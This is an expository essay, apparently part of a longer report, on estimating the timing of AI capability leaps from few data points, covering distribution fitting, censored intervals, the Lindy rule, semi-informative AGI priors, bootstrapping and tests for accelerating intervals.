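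Record-breaking can produce this pattern. Suppose each attempt's quality is an independent draw from the same distribution. After $n$ attempts, the chance that none of the next $w$ beats the record is $n/(n+w)$, since the best of all $n+w$ attempts is equally likely to be any one of them. After ten attempts, the chance of no new record is one half over the next ten and still one tenth over the next ninety. The longer a record stands, the more likely it is to be hard to beat.

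Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, found roughly this kind of tail in data from nine fields, including 385 AI tasks with 10,439 competing algorithms. Purely random search would have produced fewer records than they observed. They explain this as a mix of occasional fresh starts and small refinements of the current best solution, in which one record often leads to several more.

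Their waits are counted in attempts, though, not months. If ten times as many people start working on a task, a wait of a thousand attempts may take a tenth of the time. They also measured the wait from every attempt, not only from each record, so a long stretch without a record enters their data many times.

If $t_0$ is set to the shortest interval in the example record, 2 months, the maximum likelihood estimate of $\alpha$ is 1.06. The fitted distribution then has a mean of 36 months, although the longest observed interval is 10 months. The mean is infinite for any $\alpha$ of 1 or below.

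### How far the curves disagree

The next table shows all five curves fitted to the same four intervals. The last three columns give the chance of a leap within the coming month after waits of different lengths.

| Distribution | Half of intervals are shorter than | After 2 months | After 8 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4.2 months | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Gamma | 5.4 months | 11% | 29% | 38% |
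| Weibull | 5.7 months | 9% | 35% | 78% |
| Lognormal | 5.1 months | 14% | 20% | 14% |
| Power law | 3.8 months | 35% | 12% | 4% |

The typical interval lengths differ by about two months across the fitted distributions. But after two years without a leap, the estimated chance of one in the following month could be 4% or 78%, depending on which family of distributions the forecaster uses.

Seismologists have faced this problem at Parkfield, California, where earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck seven times between 1857 and 2004, at intervals of 12 to 38 years. In *Updating Seismic Hazard at Parkfield*, González, Gómez and Pacheco fitted five distributions to the six intervals, including the gamma, Weibull and lognormal. All five stayed within eight percentage points of the observed record, and different distributions fitted best in different parts of it.

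The curves gave similar forecasts for the first few decades. After the average interval of about 25 years, they all gave a yearly chance between 8.5% and 10%. For very long waits, the yearly chance rose towards 100% under the Weibull curve and 26% under the gamma curve, but fell towards zero under the lognormal. González and colleagues declined to choose among the curves and used their spread as rough bounds on the hazard.

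A larger sample doesn't always show which distribution fits best. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied how long 144 conjectures had gone without a proof. They tried the exponential, the lognormal and two other families, and found no significant difference in fit. They preferred the exponential because it was the simplest.

For a short list of AI leaps, it is therefore better to choose the family for reasons outside the data, such as how the developer is known to work. Where those reasons are weak, the forecaster can fit several families and report how far their forecasts differ. The choice matters least when the current wait is no longer than the intervals already observed.

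### The open interval

Suppose it is now month 32 of the example record and no leap has come since month 24. The final length of this open interval is unknown, but it must exceed eight months. Those eight months without a leap are evidence that leaps are rarer than the earlier intervals suggested.

Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. They include it in the likelihood through its survival function, the chance of lasting at least this long. For the exponential distribution, that chance is $e^{-8\lambda}$, so

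$$L(\lambda) = \lambda^4 e^{-24\lambda}\cdot e^{-8\lambda} = \lambda^4 e^{-32\lambda}$$

The estimated rate is now 4/32 per month, and the estimated mean interval rises from six months to eight. Each further month without a leap adds a quarter of a month to the mean. Including the open interval lowers the estimated chance of a leap in the next six months from 63% to 53%.

Treating the eight months as a fifth complete interval would also be wrong, because no leap happened in month 32. The mean would then be 32/5, or 6.4 months.

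The same method works for the other families, although a computer has to find the peak. For the lognormal, it raises the geometric mean from 5.1 months to about 6.1.

Leaving out open intervals biases forecasts towards early dates because long intervals are the most likely to be unfinished when the forecaster stops counting. For example, a forecaster might watch many systems for a year each, starting from a leap, when each system's leaps form a Poisson process with a true mean interval of six months. If $n$ more leaps occur in the 12 months, the completed intervals average 12/($n$+1) months, since the leaps are spread evenly across the year on average and leave an unfinished stretch at the end. Across systems with at least one completed interval, the average is 4.1 months. Watching for two years raises it to 5.6 months, still below the true six.

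Dividing the number of leaps by the total observation time, including the open interval since the last leap, gives the correct rate on average. Including the open interval removes one source of bias, but inverting the rate still tends to overestimate the mean interval when there are few leaps.

For example, in 2010 Arbesman and Courtland collected the waiting times of 18 solved mathematical problems and estimated a 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP, a famous problem in computer science, by 2024. Critics objected that the sample contained only solved problems. Hisano and Sornette later gathered 144 conjectures, 84 of which were still open. Their exponential fit implied a mean wait of 100 years, and they put the chance for P versus NP at 41%.

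### Why leaps look too regular

The shape parameters of the gamma and Weibull curves measure how regular the leaps are, and estimates of them from small samples tend to be too high. A fitted curve is centred on the observed intervals, which lie closer to their own centre than to the true one, so the fit underestimates the scatter and makes the leaps look more regular than they are.

Makalic and Schmidt (2022) showed in *Maximum likelihood estimation of the Weibull distribution with reduced bias* that, to a first approximation, the maximum likelihood estimate of the Weibull shape is too high on average by a fraction of $1.38/n$, where $n$ is the number of intervals. That would be 34% for four intervals, but the formula understates the error in very small samples. In their simulations with ten observations, the estimate was 17% too high on average, while the formula gives 14%.

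They also quote an older correction by Ross, which multiplies the fitted shape by

$$\frac{n-2}{n-0.68}$$

For four intervals the factor is 0.60, so the shape for the example record falls from 2.2 to about 1.3. With the scale refitted to match, the chance of a leap in the month after an eight-month wait drops from 35% to 21%. The factor also implies that four intervals from a completely random process, whose true shape is 1, will give a fitted shape of about 1.66 on average, which a forecaster could easily mistake for a sign of a release cycle.

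The lognormal has a milder version of the problem. Strict maximum likelihood divides the sum of the squared deviations of the logs by four, which gives a standard deviation of 0.60. Dividing by three, the usual correction for estimating the mean from the same data, gives the 0.69 used above.

Pooling many short records does not remove the effect. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) examined 204 capabilities of electronic components, such as the speed of a memory chip. A leap was counted whenever the best products improved by more than about 26% between one usable year of data and the next, which gave 109 complete intervals. Within a typical capability, the standard deviation of the intervals was 0.79 times their mean. The true ratio for an exponential distribution is 1, so the leaps might seem fairly regular.

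But that ratio alone is not evidence of regularity. It comes from 21 capabilities with about three intervals each, and three intervals drawn from an exponential distribution have an average ratio of about 0.80 by the usual formula. M'Hamdi and Jeong made a better comparison by shuffling the dates of the leaps within each capability. The real ratio differed clearly from the shuffled ones, but when they shuffled only within eight-year blocks, to allow for slow changes in the rate, the difference no longer met their threshold for significance.

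### Independence and an unchanging process

All of these fits rely on two assumptions that don't suit AI development well. They multiply the probabilities of the separate intervals, which is valid only if the intervals are independent. They also use the same parameters for every interval, which is valid only if the process that generates leaps doesn't change.

A delayed release changes the intervals on both sides of it. Suppose a developer finishes a model every six months but releases one of them two months late. The interval before that release becomes eight months and the one after it becomes four. The mean hardly changes, but the intervals vary more than the development times do, and a long interval tends to be followed by a short one.

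A distribution fitted to past intervals also leaves out announcements of upcoming releases. In September 2026, Anthropic's Mike Krieger said that two more models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, would arrive within weeks (新智元, *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了*, 2026). This was better information about those release dates than any curve fitted to past intervals could supply, but it did not establish whether the new models would count as leaps.

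Rival developers also release models at about the same time. In the first week of that September, Anthropic updated its top models on Tuesday, Meta and Google followed on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), citing a CNBC interview, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the faster pace partly to everyone returning from the summer break. In a list of leaps for the whole field, a cluster like this produces several very short intervals with a single cause. If a fit treats those intervals as independent, it counts that cause several times.

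Yin and Wang found that tasks with no recent record tended to face longer waits for a new one. This rules out a constant hazard, but it doesn't by itself show that one interval affects the next, because the time since the last record and the time until the next are parts of the same interval. A power law with independent intervals would produce the same correlation.

The assumption that the process stays the same is harder to defend. According to a count reported by 新智元, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a major model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. 财闻's *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026), which relays a report from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, puts the average release cycle of American and Chinese developers since April at 44 days, a third of what it had been. Releases are not necessarily capability leaps, but the process that produces releases has clearly changed, since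 they now come several times as often.

The inputs are growing too. Epoch AI projected that between 10 and 80 notable models would have used more than $10^{26}$ calculations in training by 2027, and the number rose quickly in every scenario. AI systems are also doing more of the research. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays of agent activity for every human workday by mid-August 2026.

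Growth of this kind can hide the distribution a forecaster wants to find. Hisano and Sornette concluded that the rising number of mathematicians hid it in their data, because most conjectures were too recent to have had a long wait. The process has since changed again. On one day in October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model, so a mean wait of 100 years, estimated from conjectures up to 2012, is a poor guide to mathematics after that release.

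One remedy is to measure the intervals in units of effort instead of months. Suppose the developer in the example record doubled its computing power every eight months. Measured in months of work at the starting level of computing power, the four intervals become roughly 16, 23, 27 and 15. They no longer shrink steadily, so a single distribution is a more reasonable choice. The forecaster must then predict future computing power to convert the result into a date, and assume that a unit of effort produces the same progress throughout.

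### Published forecasts

AI forecasters have rarely fitted any of these curves to a list of named leaps. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives a likely reason, which is that fundamental breakthroughs are so rare, and data on them so scarce, that past trends offer little basis for predicting the next one.

Some published forecasts use the same distributions without fitting them to leaps. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which estimates when AI will become a superhuman coder, states most of its simulation parameters as lognormal distributions with 80% ranges and gives the reasoning behind each. The lognormal for the example record would have an 80% range of 2.1 to 12.5 months. A range chosen by judgement can draw on more than four data points, but other people can't reproduce it from a list of dates.

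*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen's deliberately absurd forecast from early 2026, uses the intervals between releases of leading models as one of five data series. Pedersen fitted each series with a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. The release intervals fitted a straight line better than a hyperbola and did not affect the predicted date in 2034, which came entirely from a count of research papers about "emergent" behaviour.

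The closest serious attempt is *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023), in which Erdil and Sevilla began with 1,731 world records for finishing video games as fast as possible, in 25 categories. To predict when the next record would come, they modelled the logarithm of each interval as a linear trend plus normally distributed noise, so the intervals follow a lognormal distribution whose median can drift. They fitted the model only where there were at least 15 records.

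They extrapolated the trend if the intervals were growing. If the intervals were shrinking, they instead drew future intervals at random from the past ones, because they did not believe that the time between records should keep shrinking exponentially. They called this approach crude, but combined with their model of the size of each improvement, it predicted records eight weeks ahead with an average error of 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for assuming no change. The example record is far too short by their standard, but the rule would make its next interval 10, 7, 5 or 2 months with equal probability.

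Erdil and Sevilla then studied 1,552 improvements on 435 AI benchmarks, none of which had more than 13 improvements. For these benchmarks, they modelled the size of the improvements but not their timing.

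## How much a handful of intervals can say

Even if a forecaster has chosen the right family of curves, four intervals leave the curve's parameters very uncertain. The exponential distribution is the easiest case to study because its only unknown parameter is the mean interval, and a short calculation gives the range of means compatible with the record.

### The mean interval

Let $\lambda$ be the unknown rate of leaps, so that the mean interval is $1/\lambda$, and let $T$ be the total length of $n$ completed intervals. If a single interval $X$ is exponential, then $2\lambda X$ has the density $\tfrac12 e^{-y/2}$, as Treibergs (2011) shows in *Failure Time Example*. The unknown rate has dropped out of the formula. What remains is the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, which describes the sum of two squared, independent standard normal variables. Adding independent chi-squared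 variables adds their degrees of freedom, so

$$2\lambda T \sim \chi^2_{2n}$$

The example record has four intervals, so there are eight degrees of freedom, and the middle 95% of that distribution lies between 2.18 and 17.53. Since $T$ is 24 months,

$$2.18 < 48\lambda < 17.53, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 2.7 < \frac{1}{\lambda} < 22.0$$

The 95% confidence interval for the mean therefore runs from 2.7 to 22 months. If the true mean were 22 months, four intervals would total 24 months or less only 2.5% of the time. If it were 2.7 months, they would total 24 months or more only 2.5% of the time.

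This range is much wider than the roughly 2.6 to 9.4 months given by two standard errors of 1.7 months on either side of six months. That standard error was based on the scatter of the four observed intervals, which have a standard deviation of 3.4 months. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so if leaps come at random, the standard deviation is about six months and the standard error about three. The wider range is also lopsided, because a process with a long mean interval can easily produce a few short intervals by chance.

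The next table shows how the range narrows as the number of intervals grows, if they always average six months.

| Number of intervals | 95% confidence interval for the mean (months) | Upper limit divided by lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 to 237 | 146 |
| 3 | 2.5 to 29 | 12 |
| 4 | 2.7 to 22 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 3.5 to 12.5 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 4.3 to 8.9 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 5.0 to 7.4 | 1.5 |

Collecting a hundred six-month intervals would take 50 years. Most lists of AI leaps contain three to ten intervals, for which the upper limit is between four and twelve times the lower one.

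Four intervals do rule out some values of the true mean. If it were three years, the chance of four intervals fitting into 24 months would be about 0.5%. If it were one month, the chance of them lasting 24 months or more would be about one in ten million.

The same method can include an open interval. At month 32 of the example record, with no leap since month 24, $T$ is 32 and the number of completed intervals is still four. The confidence interval becomes roughly 3.1 to 29 months. (The lower limit uses ten degrees of freedom instead of eight, because the observation ended on a chosen date and not at a leap.)

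### The next interval

To forecast the next interval, we have to allow for every rate that could have produced the record. A Bayesian forecaster starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes what she believes about the rate before seeing the data. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, recommend a prior proportional to $1/\lambda$, which has the same form whether we measure time in days or years. Multiplying it by the likelihood, $\lambda^n e^{-\lambda T}$, gives the updated distribution of the rate. For any particular rate, the chance that the next interval lasts longer than $x$ is $e^{-\lambda x}$. Averaging that chance over the updated distribution gives

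$$P(X > x) = \frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda x}\,\lambda^{n-1}e^{-\lambda T}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty \lambda^{n-1}e^{-\lambda T}\,d\lambda} = \left(1+\frac{x}{T}\right)^{-n}$$

The exponent is the number of intervals, which is one less than the number of leaps. Statisticians who avoid priors derive the same formula from the ratio of the next interval to the average of the past ones. If the intervals are exponentially distributed, a 90% range from this formula contains the next interval exactly 90% of the time.

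For the example record, the median is the $x$ that makes the probability one half:

$$x = 24\,(2^{1/4}-1) \approx 4.5 \text{ months}$$

The 90% prediction interval runs from 0.3 to 27 months, or from nine days to more than two years.

Many people skip the averaging and use an exponential curve with the estimated mean of six months, which gives a 90% range of 0.3 to 18 months. The upper limit is too low because the true mean could well be longer than six months. If forecasters always set the upper limit this way after four intervals, the next interval would exceed it 11% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

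Even if we knew that the mean was exactly six months, the range would extend to 18 months, because exponential intervals vary that much. Not knowing the mean adds another nine months, and more data would reduce only that part. With ten intervals averaging six months, the upper limit would be 21 months, and with thirty it would be 19.

The lognormal distribution has two unknown parameters, the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms, which the example record puts at 1.64 and 0.69. The 90% range for the logarithm of the next interval is

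$$1.64 \pm 2.35 \times 0.69 \times \sqrt{1+\tfrac14}$$

which converts to a range of 0.8 to 32 months. Under the square root, the 1 represents the scatter of the next interval and the ¼ represents the error in the mean of four logarithms. The multiplier of 2.35 comes from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. It would be 1.64 if we knew the true standard deviation. More data would shrink the ¼ towards zero and the multiplier towards 1.64, but the 1 would stay. Treating the fitted parameters as exact gives a range of only 1.7 to 16 months, so ignorance of the parameters doubles the upper limit.

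Real records give similarly wide ranges. OpenAI's whole-numbered GPT models, from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra, have four intervals between them, totaling about 91 months. If those intervals are exponentially distributed, the median for the next one is 17 months, but the 90% range runs from about one month to more than eight years. The longer list, which adds GPT-3.5, o1-preview and o3, divides the same 91 months into seven intervals. This lowers the median to nine months, with a 90% range from three weeks to four years.

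The prior still has some influence with four intervals. Sevilla and Erdil suggest adding one imaginary event, a "virtual success", to every count, partly so that the formula still works when there are no completed intervals. This raises the exponent from 4 to 5, which lowers the example record's median to 3.6 months and its upper limit to 20 months.

### Past duration as a guide to the future

With a single interval, the formula becomes

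$$P(X > x) = \frac{T}{T+x}$$

At month 10 of the example record, the forecaster had seen one interval of 10 months and would have given even odds that the next would be longer than 10. (It turned out to be 7.)

The same expression is better known as a rule for predicting how long something will last. If a thing has existed for a time $T$, the chance that it will survive for at least another $x$ is $T/(T+x)$, so its median remaining life equals its present age. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) examines this and related patterns. The physicist J. Richard Gott applied the rule to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Assuming that his visit fell at a random moment in the Wall's history, he gave a 50% chance that it would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

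In this use of the rule, $T$ is an age and nobody has yet seen an ending, so the number of completed intervals is zero and the general formula would give a 100% chance of lasting forever. The virtual success solves this problem. Sevilla and Erdil derive it from Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next trial at $(S+1)/(N+2)$ after $S$ successes in $N$ trials. If a region has had no earthquake for ten years, the rule gives a chance of 2/3 for another quiet decade when each trial is a decade, and 11/21 when each trial is a year. As the trials get shorter, the chance approaches 1/2, which is the value of $T/(T+x)$ when $x$ equals $T$.

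Ord shows that the rule can hold even for things that don't become sturdier with age. If the hazard is constant but unknown, each further month of survival is evidence against the higher hazards. The same happens in the example record. An exponential curve with a known mean of six months gives a 15% chance of a leap in the coming month, however long the wait has been. When the mean is uncertain, the chance is 14% after two months without a leap, 12% after eight and 8% after 24. With a hundred past intervals, eight months of waiting would barely change the forecast.

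Scott Alexander applies the rule to AI trends in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He agrees with the people he is answering that every exponential trend eventually flattens into an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, but points out that the flattening need not come soon. His example is two geysers, one that last erupted 100,000 years ago and one that erupted ten minutes ago. Someone who knows nothing else about them should expect only the second to erupt within the hour. Alexander dates the era of scaling up AI from 2019, so the trend is seven years old and should continue for about another seven. The chance that it ends within two years is $1 - 7/9$, or 22%.

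Alexander offers this as a default for people who don't trust detailed models of AI progress. It is a fair reply to anyone who confidently predicts an imminent plateau without giving a reason, but it has several weaknesses as a forecast.

The estimated chance that the current trend ends within two years depends heavily on the trend's start date, which Scott Alexander describes as somewhat arbitrary. His Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists landmark discoveries that led to today's language models, including modern deep learning in 2010 and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. The chance is 11% if the trend began in 2010 and 50% if it began in 2024.

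Alexander also writes that a process will continue "on average" for as long as it already has. Under the formula he uses, the median remaining life equals the process's current age, but the average is infinite. Ord shows that a different power law, with an exponent of 2, makes the average remaining life equal to the age. Under that law, the chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years is $1-(7/9)^2$, or about 40%.

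More fundamentally, the rule applies only to someone who has no idea how long such things usually last. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), by the physicist Carlton Caves, gives the example of a woman on her fiftieth birthday, who by the rule has a one in three chance of living past 150. For each of six dogs over ten years old, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. AI development also has known time scales, such as the time needed to build a data centre or train a model.

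The rule's past successes are weaker evidence than they look. Gott gave 95% prediction ranges for how long 44 plays running in New York in May 1993 would last, and Ord reports that all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within their ranges. But Caves points out that the range for *Cats* was 100 days to 415 years. Ord shows that if people make the rule's median estimates at random moments in each thing's life, half will be too high and half too low, whatever the true distribution. Individual estimates can still be very inaccurate.

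People may not ask the question at random moments, either. A commenter on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* observed that far more people take an interest in AI late in its development than early. If their number grows exponentially, the median observer lives one doubling time before the end. The expected time remaining would then depend on how fast interest is growing, and could be much less than the field's age.

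A forecaster usually knows the intervals between earlier leaps as well as the time since the last one. At month 32 of the example record, the past-duration rule gives a median wait of eight more months. Using the four completed intervals as well reduces it to six. Sevilla and Erdil make a similar comparison for earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile. In 2022, the date of the latest earthquake alone implied a 52% chance of another by 2030. Using the latest three dates raised this to 62%, and using the latest fourteen lowered it to 56%.

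Adding older events helps only if they belong to the same process. In Astral Codex Ten's list of landmarks, the intervals since 1967 are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, and roughly two more years have passed since the last landmark. The formula gives a median wait of 11 more years for the next one. Leaving out the 43-year interval cuts the median to about four years.

### Leaps of a kind not yet seen

Forecasters often care most about an event that has never happened, so they have no intervals to fit. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson considers the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. He treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The field of AI dates from 1956, so 64 trials had failed by the end of 2020.

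Laplace's rule puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at 20%. But in 1956 the same rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson thinks this is absurd, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. He therefore replaces Laplace's starting assumption with a "semi-informative prior" based on other technologies.

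His method has four inputs. The *first-trial probability* is the chance of success on the first attempt, and the number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures reduce that chance. The forecaster must also choose when to start counting and what counts as a trial. If the first-trial probability is $1/N$ and there are $v$ virtual successes, then after $f$ failures the chance of success on the next trial is

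$$\frac{1}{N + f/v}$$

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which the first-trial probability is 1/100. After a hundred failures, the chance of success on the next trial falls to 1/200 with one virtual success but only to 1/110 with ten. More virtual successes mean a firmer initial opinion, so the same failures change it less.

Davidson prefers one virtual success. The chance of at least one success in the next $m$ trials is then

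$$\frac{m}{(N-1) + f + m}$$

This has the same form as the past-duration rule, under which the chance of an ending within time $x$ is $x/(T+x)$. The prior is equivalent to adding $N-1$ years of failure before the research begins. The next table shows how the choice of $N$ affects the forecast.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 16 years | Chance in 2021–2036, after 64 failures |
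|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

With Davidson's central value of 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the chance by only about one percentage point. A value of 1/100 roughly doubles the chance, and 1/1,000 cuts it to about a third. The prior largely determines the forecast because the record contains little information about such a rare event.

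Davidson bases his range for the first-trial probability on four groups of comparable cases. One is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, with 11 examples that took a median of 75 years. He calls all his arguments for the range "fairly weak" and says that one could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 also depends on how he defines a trial. It is 4% if trials are years, 8% if they are percentage increases in total research effort and 15% if they are percentage increases in the computing power of the largest systems. After giving some weight to each definition, and to the possibility that AGI is impossible, he settles on 8%, with plausible values from 1% to 18%.

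A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a forum copy of Epoch AI's explanation, called the method useless because a "first trial" has no clear meaning or sensible probability. A forecaster can partly avoid this objection by instead stating a median wait, the number of trials within which success has even odds. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of $1/N$ is equivalent to a median wait of $N-1$ trials. The median wait is easier to think about, but the forecaster must still choose it by judgement.

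The method also leaves out evidence of how close researchers are to the goal. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made his near-term estimates too high, because AI systems were then far from AGI. AI has advanced so much since that the omission could now make the estimates too low.

The same approach works for leaps that have no precedent in the example record. Suppose no single release has raised the index by 30 points, and the forecaster wants the chance that one will in the 12 months after month 24. The past-duration rule gives 12/(24 + 12), or 33%. If her median estimate beforehand was that such a leap would take three years, the chance is 12/(36 + 24 + 12), or 17%. If her median estimate was ten years, it is 8%. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule performs worst in this situation, where the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

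### Resampling the record

The *bootstrap*, described in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), is a popular way to measure uncertainty without choosing a distribution. The analyst draws a random sample of the same size from the original data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the estimate. After perhaps a thousand rounds, the spread of the estimates indicates how uncertain the original one was.

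For the example record, one new sample might be 7, 7, 2 and 10 months, and another might be 5, 2, 2 and 5. There are only 256 possible ordered samples, so we can list them all instead of drawing at random. The middle 95% of their means run from about 3.3 to 8.8 months, compared with 2.7 to 22 months from the chi-squared calculation.

The bootstrap range is too narrow mainly because every new sample is drawn from the same four numbers. No sample can have a mean above 10 months, even though the record is compatible with a true mean of 15 or 20. Small samples also tend to understate scatter, which narrows the bootstrap range further. With four observations, the standard deviation of the bootstrap means is 13% smaller than the usual standard error.

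Drawing the new samples from the fitted exponential curve instead gives means from 1.6 to 13 months, a wider range that still ends far below 22. This method measures how much the estimate would vary if the true mean were six months, and the estimate would vary more if the true mean were longer.

The bootstrap does even worse at predicting the next interval, because it can only produce intervals of 2, 5, 7 or 10 months. If the four past intervals and the next one are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each of the five is equally likely to be the longest. The next interval has a one in five chance of being longer than all the past ones and the same chance of being shorter than all of them, so the range from 2 to 10 months is only a 60% prediction interval. The range from the shortest to the longest past interval would be a 90% prediction interval with 19 past intervals,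 and a 95% one with 39.

### Too few points to choose a curve

All the prediction intervals for the example record depend on the assumed family of curves, and there are too few data to show which family is right. Of the five families fitted to the record, the Weibull fits best. It makes the four observed intervals 3.8 times as probable as the exponential does, but it has an extra parameter. By the usual test, an extra parameter must make the data about seven times as probable for the improvement to be significant. The Weibull makes the intervals only 1.4 times as probable as the lognormal does, and 1.6 times as probable as the power law does.

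To test how much data such comparisons need, Clauset and colleagues drew samples from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, then checked whether they could rule out a power law as the source of each. With 100 observations or fewer, they usually could not, even when the data came from the lognormal or the exponential. They suggest a rule of thumb of at least 50 observations for estimating a power law's parameters when the data are already known to follow one.

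Runchey cites this paper for the requirement of at least a few hundred events. The paper gives no single threshold for telling the curves apart, because the number needed depends on which distribution produced the data and how much of the data lies in the range where the power law might apply. Five leaps are far fewer than any of these numbers.

The choice of curve matters even when several fit equally well. Clauset and colleagues warn that such curves can differ enormously beyond the observed range, as the five fitted curves did after a two-year wait.

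## Testing whether the intervals are getting shorter

The prediction intervals calculated so far assume that leaps keep coming at the same average rate. But in the example record, each interval between leaps is shorter than the one before, which may suggest that the rate is increasing. Before measuring any increase, it helps to check how easily chance could produce the same pattern.

### The order of the intervals

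The simplest test ranks the intervals by length and checks the order in which those ranks occur. If the intervals are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, every order is equally likely. Four intervals have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, and only one runs from longest to shortest, so the chance of getting it by luck is 1/24, or 4.2%. That is just below the usual 5% threshold for significance. Three intervals have only six possible orders, so even a perfect decline has a 17% chance of arising by luck and can't be significant at that threshold.

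The 4.2% figure applies only if the forecaster decided in advance to look for shortening. A forecaster who would have found steady lengthening just as interesting should double it to 8.3%. A false alarm is even more likely if the forecaster picks a striking record out of many. If ten model lines each have four intervals and no trend, there is a 35% chance that in at least one line every interval is shorter than the one before.

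With more intervals, a record can pass the test even if some are out of order. *Duane plots*, part of an engineering handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a version called the reverse arrangement test. The analyst compares every pair of intervals and counts the pairs in which the later one is longer. A low count suggests that the intervals are shortening. Five intervals make ten pairs, and a record passes at the 5% level with at most one pair out of order. Seven intervals make 21 pairs, and up to four can be out of order.

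The next table applies the test to records from earlier sections.

| Record | Intervals (months) | Pairs with the later interval longer | Chance of so few by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example record | 10, 7, 5, 2 | 0 of 6 | 4.2% |
| Example record, leaps of 5 points or more | 6, 4, 4, 3, 5, 2 | 3 of 15 | 6.8% |
| ECI record, leaps of 2 points or more | 3.2, 3.9, 3.7, 3.4, 0.8, 2.8, 1.6 | 5 of 21 | 6.8% |
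| ECI record, leaps of 2.1 points or more | 3.2, 3.9, 3.7, 3.4, 3.5, 1.6 | 5 of 15 | 23% |
| GPT-2 to GPT-6, whole numbers only | 15, 34, 29, 13 | 2 of 6 | 38% |

Only the example record passes the test, and it stops passing when the forecaster counts smaller leaps. For the ECI, raising the threshold by a tenth of a point, which drops GPT-5.2 Pro from the list, more than triples the probability. The last three intervals between OpenAI's whole-numbered models get steadily shorter, but three intervals would do that by chance one time in six.

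A failed test is not much evidence of a steady rate either. Suppose the rate of leaps doubled after every leap and each interval was exponentially distributed. Four intervals would then shrink at every step only 20% of the time, so the test would usually miss the acceleration.

### The Laplace test

A forecaster can also use the lengths of the intervals. If leaps arrive at a constant rate during some period, their dates should be spread evenly across it, with an average near the middle. If the rate is rising, more of them should fall in the later part. The Laplace test measures how far the average date lies from the middle. Lindqvist (2014), in *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis*, gives the statistic as

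$$W = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(S_i - \tau/2)}{\tau\sqrt{n/12}}$$

where $S_i$ is the date of leap $i$, $n$ is the number of leaps and $\tau$ is the length of the period. The denominator is the standard deviation of the sum when dates are spread at random, so $W$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution if there is no trend.

The example record runs from the leap at month 0 to the leap at month 24. Those two leaps define the period, so only the three between them, at months 10, 17 and 22, count towards $n$. Their differences from the midpoint, month 12, are −2, 5 and 10, which add up to 13. The denominator is 24 × √(3/12), or 12, so $W$ is 13/12, or about 1.08. Under the normal approximation, a steady process would give a value at least that high about 14% of the time. The exact probability is 14.7%, so the approximation is good even for three dates.

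Counting the leap at month 24 as a fourth date would make the evidence look stronger than it is. $W$ would rise to 1.80 and the probability would fall to 3.6%, but the forecaster ended the record at that leap, so it comes at the end of the period whether or not the intervals are getting shorter.

The opposite mistake is to leave out a long wait since the last leap. Suppose it is month 32 and the last leap was in month 24. The period is now 32 months long and contains four dates, which makes $W$ 0.49 and the probability 31%. The order test also changes, because the open interval of eight months is already longer than three of the four before it. Kvaløy and Lindqvist (2019), in *A Class of Tests for Trend in Time Censored Recurrent Event Data*, cite earlier work showing that leaving out the open interval can cause considerable bias.

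### Why the two tests disagree

At month 24, the order test gives 4.2% and the Laplace test 14%. The results differ partly because the tests respond to different features of a record. Intervals of 6.3, 6.1, 5.9 and 5.7 months fall steadily, so the order test gives them the same 4.2% as the example record. But the leaps are almost evenly spaced, and the Laplace test gives 47%. Intervals of 18, 1, 2 and 3 months give the opposite result. Three of the six pairs are out of order, which is the average for a random sequence, but the Laplace probability is 3.3% because the leaps bunch together after a long wait.

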